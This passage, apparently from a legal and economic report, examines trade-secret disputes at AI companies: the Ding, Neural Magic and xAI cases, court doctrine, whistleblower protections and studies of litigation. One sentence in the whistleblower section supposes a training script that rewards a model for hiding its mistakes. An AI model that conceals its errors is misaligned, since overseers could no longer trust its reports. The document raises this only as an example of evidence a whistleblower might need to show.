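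In October OpenAI made a similar accusation in reverse. It told the court that a man who had left Apple for OpenAI, and returned to Apple six months later, had sent more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. He allegedly sent some of them just after midnight on his last day, June 2, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it found this out through a forensic investigation "arising from this lawsuit". Apple replied that it could not find any confidential information from OpenAI. The court had made no finding on either side's claims by mid-October.

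### What the cases have in common

| Copying | What the person had signed | What revealed it | Time to discovery | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, May 2022 to May 2023 | Employment agreement and code of conduct | A tip, then a search of old logs | 19 months from the first upload | Seven theft convictions, a sentence of just under a year, an appeal |
| Ding, December 2023 | The same | Google's monitoring | Six days at most | A false affidavit of deletion |
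| Li, July 2025 (alleged) | Agreement on confidentiality and inventions | A review of security logs | 17 days | Restraining order in September 2025 |
| Former OpenAI employee, June 2026 (alleged) | Not stated in press reports | A forensic investigation prompted by Apple's lawsuit | Four and a half months at most | OpenAI raised it in court; Apple says it found no such files |

Logs helped only after someone read them. Google had a record of Ding's uploads for a year and a half before anyone checked it, and OpenAI apparently checked its logs only after Apple had sued it. Reading every log closely is impractical at a company where many thousands of engineers move files all day, because almost every alert would be false. Scanning all of GitHub for one company's code is impractical for the same reason.

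Searching only the month before a resignation can catch some copying but miss earlier uploads. Li allegedly copied his files three days before he resigned, and the OpenAI employee sent some of his on the day he left. In Ding's case, however, such a search would have shown Google only the upload it already knew about. Google had to go back almost eight months from his resignation to find the most recent of the earlier uploads, and 19 months to find them all.

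Public monitoring could not have found any of this copying, because every copy went to a private account or device. Neural Magic's suit against Meta is unusual because the disputed code had allegedly appeared in a public repository. Ding publicly presented himself in Beijing as the head of an AI company while he was a Google engineer. A search for code would not have found this, and word of the pitch took 35 days to reach Google's security staff.

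### Copying that never reaches a court

Like news reports of accidental leaks, court records are incomplete. They include only copying that somebody detected and thought worth pursuing, which skews the evidence in several ways.

Court records make discovery look faster than it is because they leave out copying that nobody has found yet. Suppose that insiders at a company make ten copies in January, and the company finds five after one month and the other five after three years. At the end of the first year, the court records will show five cases, each discovered within a month, but the average for all ten copies is 18.5 months. Li's case may be misleading in the same way. If other engineers copied files in the summer of 2025 and hid it better, their employers may not know yet.

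Ding's own case nearly didn't reach court. Google received the tip nine days before his flight to Beijing. Without it, Google would have had only a resignation, a signed affidavit and one closed incident from early December.

Court records probably omit many small incidents because companies resolve them privately. Google detected an upload by Ding within days, an investigator confronted him, and the company closed the matter after he signed an affidavit. If he had told the truth in it, both the monitoring and the paperwork would have worked, and no outsider would have heard of the incident. A lawsuit is expensive and public, so it makes little sense against an engineer who kept a folder of old scripts and returned it when asked.

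Court records also make confidentiality agreements look less effective than they may be. Ding and Li had both signed one and, if xAI is right about Li, both ignored it. But every Google employee signs the agreement that Ding signed, so any Google engineer who ends up in court for copying files will have signed it, however many people such agreements deter. People who considered copying something and decided against it do not appear in the records. To measure deterrence, a researcher would have to compare similar workers with and without such agreements, or under stricter and looser rules.

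Copying that leaves files behind is also far easier to prove. Prosecutors could show the jury Ding's uploads with their dates. If he had only described the main design choices to his colleagues at Zhisuan from memory, there would probably have been no case. These disputes rely almost entirely on logs, partly because of what courts need as proof, so they are a poor guide to how most knowledge leaves a company.

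OpenAI's accusation, if true, hints that much copying by insiders may go undetected. The company was not investigating this employee when he left, and it found his alleged copying because a lawsuit about something else gave it a reason to search. A company could estimate its true rate of copying by searching the full logs of a random sample of former employees, whether or not anyone suspected them. If it examined 200 people and found that six had taken confidential files, the true rate would probably lie between 1% and 6%. This estimate would still exclude any copying that the logs could not record.

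## What courts will and will not enforce

A company that has traced its code to a former employee or a competitor can sue. It must identify the secret, show that it took reasonable measures to protect it, and prove that the defendant wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used it. It can then ask for a permanent injunction or damages. Few civil suits over AI code have tested all these steps. Neural Magic's suit against Meta came within a month of trial before settling, and xAI's suit against OpenAI failed at the start.

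### Neural Magic's suit against Meta

MIT researchers Nir Shavit and Alexander Matveev founded Neural Magic to run neural networks on ordinary processors instead of expensive graphics chips. In March 2018 they hired Aleksandar Zlateski as technology director and first employee. His contract forbade him to reveal trade secrets or other confidential information, including software code, during the job or at any time afterwards. It also had a non-compete clause restricting where he could work next.

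Zlateski helped write Neural Magic's compiler, a program that turns a neural network into instructions for a processor. In a sparse network most of the weights are zero, and multiplying by zero wastes time, so a good compiler produces instructions that skip the zeros. This code is for running models, not training them, although the company said some of its related techniques also sped up training.

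In July 2019 Zlateski left for Facebook (now Meta). According to Neural Magic's *Complaint* (2020), he assured Neural Magic that his new work would be unrelated, and the company reminded him to keep its information confidential. In November Facebook published a compiler for sparse networks on GitHub.

Neural Magic did not notice the code on GitHub for about two months. On January 18, 2020, Matveev saw a LinkedIn post by a Facebook engineer, with notes that credited Zlateski for contributions "to sparse kernels". Neural Magic looked at the code only after that, and the GitHub history listed Zlateski as its first reviewer. The company ran the two compilers side by side and concluded that they used the same algorithms. Token matching might have missed this, because Neural Magic was complaining more about copied methods than copied lines. The company would probably have found the code in November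 if it had checked its former technology director's GitHub activity.

Neural Magic's lawyers asked Facebook to remove the code four days after the LinkedIn post. Facebook refused, and on March 4 Neural Magic sued Facebook and Zlateski and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until trial. Judge Denise Casper denied the injunction on May 29. She doubted both that the code and algorithms were trade secrets and that the defendants had obtained them by improper means, as Mealey's *Questions Prevent Tech Company's Bid For Injunction In Trade Secrets Dispute* (2020) reports. Facebook could therefore leave the compiler on GitHub while the case continued.

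The next big ruling came in January 2023, after Meta asked for summary judgment, which a judge grants when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Casper let Neural Magic go to trial on 40 of its 41 claimed secrets, according to The Business Standard's *Meta must face trial over AI trade secrets, judge says*. In *Neural Magic, Inc. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, she also let the company pursue Zlateski for breach of the confidentiality clause, but rejected its claims under the non-compete clause and a state law on unfair business practices. A judge must read the evidence in favour of the side resisting summary judgment, so her ruling was not a finding that any of the 40 was a trade secret or that anyone had stolen it.

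Neural Magic and Meta told the court on August 8, 2023 that they had settled, as Law360's *Neural Magic, Inc. v. Meta Platforms, Inc. and Aleksander Zlateski* records, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

Facebook published the compiler on GitHub, which helped Neural Magic by letting it examine the code. If Facebook had used the compiler only on its own servers, Neural Magic might never have suspected anything. But by the time of the settlement, the code had been public for three years and nine months, and even a complete victory at trial could not have retrieved the copies other people had made.

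### Identifying the secret

A defendant accused of stealing "our source code" can't answer without knowing which part the owner considers secret. For this reason, a California judge in 2020 refused the email-security company Proofpoint an early injunction against Vade Secure, another email-security company. According to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2020), the judge ruled that the source code was not a trade secret on its own and that Proofpoint had not shown which aspects of it were secret. Proofpoint later did so, and in 2021 a jury awarded it about $14 million.

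The requirement makes sense for training code because much of it is common knowledge. In the earlier example of an 800-line training script, nearly all the lines would load data, save progress and run a standard training loop. The company's real secret was the proportions of four kinds of data. If the company claimed the whole script, a competitor could point to public tutorials containing most of it, but if it claimed only the exact proportions, a competitor that used slightly different ones could deny using the secret.

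Neural Magic dealt with this by claiming 41 separate secrets, so it still had 40 after losing one. This approach is expensive because the owner needs evidence of secrecy, value and misappropriation for each secret.

Courts disagree about when an owner has to be this precise. California law requires the owner to identify the secret with reasonable particularity before it can demand the other side's documents. Otherwise, the owner could read a competitor's files and then claim to have invented whatever it found there. However, an owner often doesn't know what a former employee took until it sees those files. In *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that federal law has no such deadline.

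The owner may also have to prove that competitors could not readily have worked out the secret. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies, which makes electronic components, because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the defendant had to prove that competitors could have done so (Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*). The owner of a training method could find this hard to prove, because laboratories work on the same problems with similar tools, and a technique that one keeps secret may appear in another's published paper within months.

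### Showing reasonable measures

Neural Magic made every employee sign a confidentiality agreement. It also used encrypted connections and login keys for its network, kept its servers behind a firewall, and issued electronic keycards for its office. It did not list searching public code among these precautions, and it learned of the publication by chance. Its case still survived summary judgment, which suggests that a company can get to trial without monitoring public code.

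Going without a confidentiality agreement is riskier. In *Yellowfin Yachts v. Barker Boatworks* (2018), a federal appeals court rejected a boat builder's claim over its customer data. The employee had refused to sign an agreement, and the company had encouraged him to keep the data on his own phone and laptop. An AI company that let engineers keep training scripts on their personal machines would have a similar problem, though a signed agreement would strengthen its position.

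### Why xAI's suit against OpenAI failed

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, after eight of its engineers and executives had left in quick succession, most of them for OpenAI. It accused two of them, including Xuechen Li, of copying its source code. It also pointed out that several had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and had downloaded company files while they were negotiating their new jobs.

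Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI on February 24, 2026. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so she did not rule on whether anyone had copied the code. The Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* reports that she thought xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees. But OpenAI was the only defendant, and "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself", she wrote, as quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft*. xAI had not alleged that OpenAI asked anyone to take the code, received it or used it.

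xAI also argued that OpenAI was responsible for its employees' acts. An employer is usually liable for what its staff do as part of their work, but the alleged copying took place before the engineers had started at OpenAI. Li never started there at all, because OpenAI withdrew his job offer after Lin's restraining order of September 2025. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, points out that this early success hurt xAI's later suit, since OpenAI could hardly have used Li's files through a job he never took. xAI was probably still right to ask for the order. If Li did have its code, keeping the code away from a competitor was worth more than a better claim for damages.

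Lin gave xAI three weeks to rewrite its complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, but she refused because it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

The new version focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and wanted to know how xAI had used the technique for its chatbot Grok 4. On June 15 Lin dismissed the suit for good. She found no sign that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that its engineers knew he might have done so (Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026)). The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) quotes her concern that a ruling for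 xAI could make employers liable whenever they asked candidates about their previous work, which they routinely do. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* that even on xAI's account, OpenAI had only heard what Li told it, which federal law does not treat as misappropriation. In July xAI gave notice of appeal, and OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs.

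A new employer has not signed the recruit's old confidentiality agreement, so it can't breach that agreement. Its liability depends on what it does and what it knows or has reason to know. In many states, a former employer can argue that a former employee in a very similar job will inevitably use its secrets. Courts in California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, reject that argument.

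One objection is that this rewards employers for not asking questions, since a company that never checks what its recruits bring with them will seldom know that it has received a secret. The former employer can reduce this problem by sending the new one a letter that names the person and describes the files. The new employer then has reason to know where the material came from, and continuing to use it becomes much riskier. Neural Magic sent Facebook a letter like this within days of the LinkedIn post. The letter did not get the code removed, but Facebook could not later say that nobody had told it about the claim.

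### Proving that stolen code shaped a model

If xAI's suit had continued, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used the code. Sometimes a stolen program leaves visible traces in a product. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* cites the case of Autodesk, a design software maker, which alleged that a competitor's program had the same odd bugs as its own. A judge let that case go ahead because wholesale copying was the only likely explanation for the shared bugs.

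A trained model does not contain a copy of its training code. The code determines how the weights change during training, but only the weights go into the finished model. Another team could write different code and get a model that behaves in much the same way.

Beck Reed Riden connects this problem to the fact that nobody fully understands how large models work, and quotes the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic admitting as much. But this confuses how the weights produce an answer with how engineers produced the weights. Engineers record the second process in scripts and experiment logs that anyone with access can read, so tracing it depends little on understanding the model's inner workings. However, those records are on the competitor's computers, and the owner sees them only if its claim survives long enough for the court to order their disclosure.

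The logs could be good evidence for or against copying. In the example of the four data proportions, suppose each is a multiple of half a percentage point, and independent teams usually choose each of the first three from the same ten values. The fourth follows from the others because they must add up to 100%, so there are 1,000 combinations. If all are equally likely, an independent team has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing exactly the same mixture. A competitor whose first experiment already used that mixture would need to explain where it came from. If its logs showed months of trials that gradually led there, the match would be much less suspicious.

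Without access to the logs, an owner can argue that the competitor worked implausibly fast. Former executives of WeRide, a self-driving car company, allegedly took its source code and founded a competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left, AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities that WeRide's expert thought nobody could have developed independently in that time. AllRide also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it elsewhere. In 2019 a federal judge found this enough for a preliminary injunction. He later ruled against AllRide because it had destroyed evidence.

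The argument from speed is weaker now than in 2019. AI systems write much of the code at leading laboratories, and in Moumoula and colleagues' tests they rewrote whole projects in about half an hour. An expert today would have trouble testifying that ten weeks was too short to build something. New abilities also appear so often across the industry that a sudden improvement in one company's model is poor evidence of theft.

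### Orders and damages

An owner usually wants a court order quickly, before its code spreads. To get one before trial, it has to show, among other things, that it is likely to win, using whatever evidence it has at the start.

| Case | What the owner wanted | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeRide v. Huang, 2019 | A stop to the use of its code | Granted | Implausibly fast development |
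| Proofpoint v. Vade Secure, 2020 | A stop to use, and return of its information | Refused | Proofpoint had not identified the secret parts |
| Neural Magic v. Facebook, 2020 | A stop to Zlateski's disputed work | Refused | Doubts about secrecy and improper means |
| xAI v. Li, 2025 | Surrender of devices and limits on his work | Granted temporarily | Alleged breach of his agreement |

The owners who succeeded had either a log of specific files or a suspicious timetable. Neural Magic had public code and a test result, and the central question in its dispute was whether the methods in that code had ever been secret. Beck Reed Riden, which represented Zlateski, publicised the refusal as a victory over an attempt to enforce a non-compete.

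Apple may do better in its hardware case against OpenAI than xAI did in its own case, because Apple alleges wrongdoing by OpenAI itself. In October 2026 Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar the use of Apple's information (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). He was less willing to let Apple inspect every device and repository that held its secrets, which he called a "huge ask". OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). The first promise was a small concession, since OpenAI says it does not need the information.

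Damages are hard to calculate when the competitor uses the code internally and never sells it. One of Neural Magic's experts estimated that Meta owed about $766 million in royalties (Elkins, 2023, *Meta faces trial over stolen AI trade secrets*). Another put the start-up's loss of value at more than $880 million, but Judge Casper excluded that opinion from the trial. Neural Magic had raised $20 million from investors by the time it sued. The software company Red Hat agreed to buy it in November 2024, after the settlement, so the publication had not made the business worthless.

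An individual can't pay sums like these. Zlateski's base salary at Neural Magic was $165,000, so the royalty estimate equals more than 4,600 years of his salary. In practice, an owner who wants substantial compensation has to prove a claim against the new employer, the kind of claim xAI failed to make.

### Does accidental publication end protection?

A company that publishes its own training script by mistake may have to show that the script is still a trade secret. To decide this, US courts have mostly looked at how widely the material had spread.

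In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court refused to order one defendant to stop posting a program for decrypting DVDs, because the information was already widely available on many websites before the industry asked for an injunction. But the court added that publishing a secret on the internet does not necessarily destroy its secrecy if the publication is sufficiently obscure or brief.

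The following year a federal judge in New York took a similar view. After part of the source code for Microsoft Windows leaked onto the internet, William Genovese offered a copy for sale on his website. He argued that the code was no longer a trade secret. In *United States v. Genovese* (2005), the judge replied that a temporary, accidental or illicit release does not end protection unless the information becomes generally known or readily available by proper means. Genovese had described the code as "jacked" and asked for money, which suggested that he did not consider it common property.

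Owners can also point to the federal definition, which depends on what competitors generally know. One stranger's download does not make a script generally known. The statute also expressly covers people who learn a trade secret "by accident or mistake", and that provision would have little purpose if every accident ended protection. A strict rule would also let one careless engineer or anonymous thief quickly destroy the value of years of investment.

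The US Supreme Court wrote in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. People who read a public repository have no such duty. An owner who publishes code by mistake was also in the best position to prevent the mistake, and a careless release is evidence that the owner did not take reasonable measures to keep the code secret. It is also hard to tell how many people read the material. In *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), a federal judge in Virginia considered ten days on an internet discussion group long enough to make Church of Scientology documents public.

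The rule based on how far the code actually spread fits the statute better, but it helps only owners who act fast. A training script that was in an obscure repository for a weekend has a good chance of remaining a trade secret. The company's best evidence that almost nobody saw it might be GitHub's traffic page, which shows a repository's owner the number of visits and copies over the previous 14 days. The company loses that evidence if an engineer deletes the repository before saving the page.

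Anthropic would find it much harder to claim trade secrets in the leaked Claude Code source, since thousands of people copied the code and journalists described its design. A court would still have to consider each claimed secret separately. An unnoticed detail in one of the 1,900 files might qualify, but the widely discussed memory system almost certainly would not.

### What a confidentiality agreement cannot forbid

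An agreement can cover more than trade secrets. In October 2020, Judge Casper let Neural Magic pursue some claims over confidential information that might not qualify as a trade secret, according to K&L Gates' *District Court Judge Takes Narrow View of Preemption* (2020). But courts will not let an employer claim everything a person learned at work.

Employees keep their general skill and experience. An engineer who has spent three years training large models will have become better at diagnosing failed runs, and she may use that ability anywhere. The four data proportions belong to her employer. Much of what she knows falls between these two categories, such as her sense that a certain kind of data usually helps when added late in training.

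Zlateski's history shows how hard it is to separate an employee's earlier expertise from an employer's trade secrets. He had researched faster neural networks on ordinary processors at MIT before Neural Magic existed, and both founders knew it. The defendants said this work had included sparse networks, while Neural Magic said it had covered only dense ones, in which most weights are not zero. A jury would probably have had to decide how much of his expertise he had brought with him. An employer can reduce such disputes by listing a new employee's earlier work in the contract, though the employee may forget to mention some of it.

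California voids almost all non-compete clauses, and since 2024 it has applied this rule to contracts signed in other states. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a national ban in 2024, but a court blocked it before it took effect and the agency later dropped its appeal. In states that still allow the clauses, an employer can keep an engineer away from competitors for a limited time without proving that she took anything. An employer in California has to rely on the confidentiality agreement.

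A California employer can't get around the ban by writing a broad confidentiality agreement either. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), an investment firm's agreement defined confidential information so widely that a former employee could hardly have worked in his field again. A state appeals court treated the agreement as a de facto non-compete and refused to enforce it. An AI company that claims "all machine-learning knowledge acquired during employment" as confidential could likewise lose the protection that a narrower clause would have given its training code.

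### Reporting crimes and safety risks

Section 1833 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court document filed under seal, which the public can't read. Employers have to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't can still sue the employee, but can't recover its legal fees or the extra damages for wilful misappropriation.

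The immunity does not always prevent a lawsuit. Timothy Loftus, an employee of the insurer Unum, took company documents and gave them to his lawyer. In 2016, a federal judge refused to dismiss Unum's lawsuit against him because the court did not yet have evidence of what the documents contained or what he meant to do with them. Section 1833 also does not protect someone who posts a training script on GitHub to draw attention to a danger, or who sends it to a journalist.

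Its larger gap for AI workers is that it covers only suspected violations of law. An engineer may believe her company is about to release a dangerous model without enough testing, but the release may be legal.

California partly filled this gap with Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest AI models may not use contracts to stop certain employees from reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for reporting it. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to investigate. The largest of these developers must also provide an anonymous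 internal channel for reports.

These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who writes training code and notices something alarming might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a legal violation. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would cover more AI workers, including contractors.

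### The dispute over silence

OpenAI's exit agreements made this a public issue in 2024. In May, Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep that promise secret, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company's approach to safety, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company said it would not enforce the terms or take anyone's equity. In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies in an open letter to stop using such agreements and to let staff raise concerns with outsiders, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.

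A company can require employees to keep its code confidential without making them promise not to criticise it. But even ordinary confidentiality rules can discourage people from discussing safety. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says the leak was a document about future safety and security measures, which he had checked for anything sensitive and then sent to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI said it did not fire him because of his concerns about security. Employees who aren't sure which account is right have good reason to keep quiet.

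Defenders of strong confidentiality can also argue that it improves safety. If a company trusts its staff to keep secrets, it can show its training code to more of them, including the people who look for dangers. If it expects leaks, it will restrict each person to a small part of the work, and fewer people will see enough to notice a problem. Some safety findings are also dangerous to publish, such as the exact prompts that get a model to help with a biological weapon. And a company that invests in a safer training method may lose the commercial benefit if a competitor learns the method for free.

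Critics reply that companies decide what counts as confidential and have a financial interest in hiding bad results. Outsiders can't see the evidence, so employees may be the only people who can contradict a company's public statements. Laws that protect only reports to officials also work only if the officials understand the reports and act on them.

How much these interests conflict depends on whether an employee can explain the danger without revealing the code. Usually she can. For example, she can warn that a company skipped a promised test, or released a model that had failed one, without disclosing a training script. But sometimes the code is the evidence. If a line in a training script rewards a model for hiding its mistakes, an investigator would want to see that line. A confidential report to someone with the authority to read the code serves both interests better than silence or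 publication, so it is hard to justify the narrow coverage of Senate Bill 53 on grounds of secrecy alone.

### The European Union's rules

The EU Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret much as US law does and also allows independent discovery and reverse engineering. It expressly protects employees' use of the experience and skills they honestly acquire in the normal course of their work.

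EU law's exception for whistleblowers is wider than section 1833. It covers people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest, and it does not require them to confine their disclosures to officials and lawyers. A separate exception protects freedom of expression, including journalism. An engineer who took a serious safety concern to a newspaper would therefore have a better defence against a trade-secret claim in the EU than in the United States, though a national court would still have to weigh her reasons.

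The directive also lets member states limit the damages that employees owe their employers for disclosing a secret unintentionally. In a country that does so, an engineer who left a repository public by mistake might owe her employer little or nothing, however much the leak cost.

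## Statistical studies of confidentiality rules and trade-secret lawsuits

Researchers need to compare many firms or workers to learn how often people take company files and whether rules or agreements stop them, because a court case shows only what one person did with one company's files. Companies rarely disclose leaks, so most researchers have measured something else, such as lawsuits, patents or research spending, though one recent experiment measured leaks directly.

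### Whom owners sue

In *A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts* (2010), Almeling, Snyder and colleagues, trade-secret litigators at a large law firm, analysed 394 written decisions by federal trial courts. They read every decision their search found from 2008 and a random quarter of those from 1950 to 2007, and kept the ones that ruled on trade-secret law. They excluded claims based only on breach of a confidentiality agreement.

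| Accused party | 1950–2007 (273 decisions) | 2008 (121 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Current or former employee | 52% | 59% |
| Business partner, such as a supplier or licensee | 40% | 31% |
| Unrelated outsider | 3% | 8% |
| Other or unknown | 7% | 5% |

Some cases involved both employees and business partners, so the first column adds up to more than 100%. In a companion study of 358 decisions by state appeals courts from 1995 to 2009, the accused was an employee or business partner in more than 90% of cases, according to *New article on trade secret litigation in state courts released* (2011).

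Almeling and colleagues conclude that fears of unknown spies and hackers may be overblown. Their data support this only weakly, because owners can sue only people they can identify, and a hacker is much harder to identify than a former engineer who now works for a competitor. Only about one in ten of the decisions they studied involved software, while nearly a third involved customer lists.

### Which precautions judges credited

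In 37% of the decisions, judges ruled on whether the owner had taken reasonable measures. For these, Almeling and colleagues calculated which precautions went with a ruling in the owner's favour. The odds of such a ruling were almost 25 times as high when the owner had confidentiality agreements with employees, almost 43 times as high when it had them with business partners, and more than 18 times as high when it limited access to certain people.

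If an owner without agreements had a 50% chance of a favourable ruling, odds of 25 to 1 would raise it to 96%. The ruling would be about twice as likely, not 25 times as likely.

The estimated effect of confidentiality agreements on rulings is probably too high. The calculation had to drop several cases, which Almeling and colleagues warn can inflate the results. Judges also seldom list everything an owner did. They mentioned agreements with employees in only 44 of the 394 decisions, although such agreements have been standard in large companies since the 1960s. A judge who is about to rule for the owner has more reason to mention them, which would make agreements look more persuasive than they are.

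Surveillance of any kind appeared in two of the 394 decisions. The study had no category for searching public code, and GitHub opened only in 2008, so these figures can't predict how a judge today would treat a company based on whether it monitors public code.

The study also bears on contractors. Trade-secret owners won 42% of their requests for an early court order against employees but 23% of those against business partners. The second figure comes from 26 decisions, but the difference was statistically significant. Almeling and colleagues suggest that an owner can investigate a former employee thoroughly before suing, while a partner's records are mostly out of reach. An AI company whose data supplier leaks its instructions would have the same difficulty investigating the supplier.

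### Lawsuits since 2016

The consulting firm CRA's *Trade Secret Litigation Watch* (2026) counts 1,552 trade-secret cases filed in federal courts in 2025, 20% more than in 2024 and the most since the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. In California's federal courts, the number rose from 120 to 208, according to Daily Journal's *Boom times for trade secret cases and antitrust settlements* (2026).

CRA also reports that AI-related filings rose 92% from the first half of 2025. A rise from 12 cases to 23 would also be 92%, so the percentage alone does not show that such suits are common.

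Trade-secret lawsuits can increase without any increase in copying. LexisNexis' *Tracking trends in trade secret litigation* links the growth in lawsuits to changing business practices, more movement between jobs and the lasting effect of the 2016 act. Companies that keep better logs will also find more copying to sue over, even if their staff copy no more than before.

Most often, trade-secret lawsuits still end in settlement, but they settle much less often than other civil cases, according to the legal-data company Lex Machina (2026). ABA Journal's *Record number of trade secret case filed in 2025, new report says* notes that the company's analysis of 2016 to 2025 also found that a smaller share of these cases now settles and that they take longer.

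Few trade-secret lawsuits reach a verdict. *A comprehensive study of trade secret* (2016), a review of research on damages in federal cases from 2000 to 2014, reports that about 6% of cases filed did. At that rate, the 2025 filings would produce about 93 verdicts. Those cases would be unrepresentative, because two sides that agree on who is likely to win have good reason to settle. The percentage of verdicts that owners win is therefore a poor estimate of how an ordinary claim would turn out.

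### Comparing states before and after a new law

Lawsuits show what happens after a dispute starts. To test whether stronger secrecy law changes how companies behave in general, economists have used differences in when American states changed their laws.

Suppose a state strengthens its trade-secret law, and two years later its firms' annual research spending has risen from $100 million to $112 million, or 12%. Some of that increase might have happened anyway. In a similar state that kept its old law, spending has risen from $50 million to $54 million, or 8%. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two increases, four percentage points.

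This method assumes that spending in both states would have grown at the same rate without the new law. If a big laboratory happened to open in the first state that year, the estimate would wrongly include its spending as an effect of the law. Using many states that changed their laws in different years reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, studied the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that most states have adopted since 1979. Png built an index of how strongly each state protected trade secrets and compared it with companies' research spending from 1979 to 1998. The act was associated with 3.2% more research spending for the average pharmaceutical company and 3.1% more for the average maker of computers and office equipment. Png found no significant change among makers of soaps and cleaners or industrial machinery.

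One reading is that high-technology companies expected to keep more of the benefit of their research. They could have expected this even if the law never prevented a leak, as long as it made lawsuits easier to win.

Png's *Secrecy and Patents* also examines the act's effect on patenting. A state may strengthen its secrecy law because local companies have begun to prefer secrecy to patents, and a simple comparison would then confuse cause and effect. To avoid this, Png used the states' records of adopting other uniform laws. A legislature that readily adopts model laws on unrelated subjects will probably adopt this one too, whatever its inventors are doing. By this estimate, companies had 38.6% fewer patents one year after the act, with smaller effects later.

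The drop was larger where courts enforced non-competes weakly. Perhaps companies that cannot stop their staff from joining a competitor benefit more from a strong secrecy law, as California's AI companies might.

Ganglmair and Reimers (2019), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, found that the act reduced patenting most for processes, which outsiders can't easily see. Training methods are processes of this kind.

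The 2016 federal act is harder to study because it took effect in every state at once. Hussinger (2026), in *Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets?*, compared industries where trade secrets had been more important before the act with those where they had been less important. After the act, more firms declared that they had trade secrets, and the increase was greatest in research-intensive manufacturing. If companies now keep more of their knowledge as trade secrets, they have more to lose when a file leaks, but the number of declarations can't show whether leaks have become more or less common.

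### When courts can block a new job

In some states, the doctrine of inevitable disclosure lets a judge temporarily bar a person from a job she could not do without using her old employer's secrets. In the best-known case, PepsiCo sued to stop William Redmond, who managed sports drinks, from taking a similar job at Quaker. In December 1994 a court barred him from the job until the following May, even though he had no non-compete and had agreed in writing with Quaker not to disclose anyone else's secrets.

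Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade secrets and innovation*, used state court rulings on the inevitable disclosure doctrine as a natural experiment. They compared inventors in states that had accepted the doctrine with inventors elsewhere, drawing on data for 353,889 American inventors between 1976 and 2003. They counted each inventor's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often.

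The weighted count fell by 4 to 6% in the two to four years after a state accepted the doctrine. In Illinois, where the PepsiCo case took place, it fell by 7% compared with seven other Midwestern states. Rulings against the doctrine had no detectable effect, as one would expect if they left the law unchanged.

After five years the effect was no longer statistically significant, but that may be because the sample was smaller. Only inventors who experienced a change in the law count towards the estimate, and their number fell from 23,527 at two years to 11,777 at five.

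Contigiani and colleagues found that part of the fall in patents came from employers switching to secrecy, as in Png's study. But patents also fell among inventors whose employers were unlikely to make that switch. The researchers' preferred explanation is that inventors put less effort into impressive inventions when other employers can't easily hire them. The researchers found no support for the idea that inventors suffered from meeting fewer new colleagues.

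These findings don't show whether the doctrine prevented any secrets from leaking. They do suggest that the extra control has drawbacks for employers, and an AI company that wanted courts to stop its researchers from taking new jobs might end up with less inventive researchers.

### What happens when agreements get narrower

Comparing companies that use confidentiality agreements with companies that don't is a poor test of whether the agreements work, because companies with valuable secrets are the most likely to use them. These companies may suffer more theft than others even if their agreements reduce theft.

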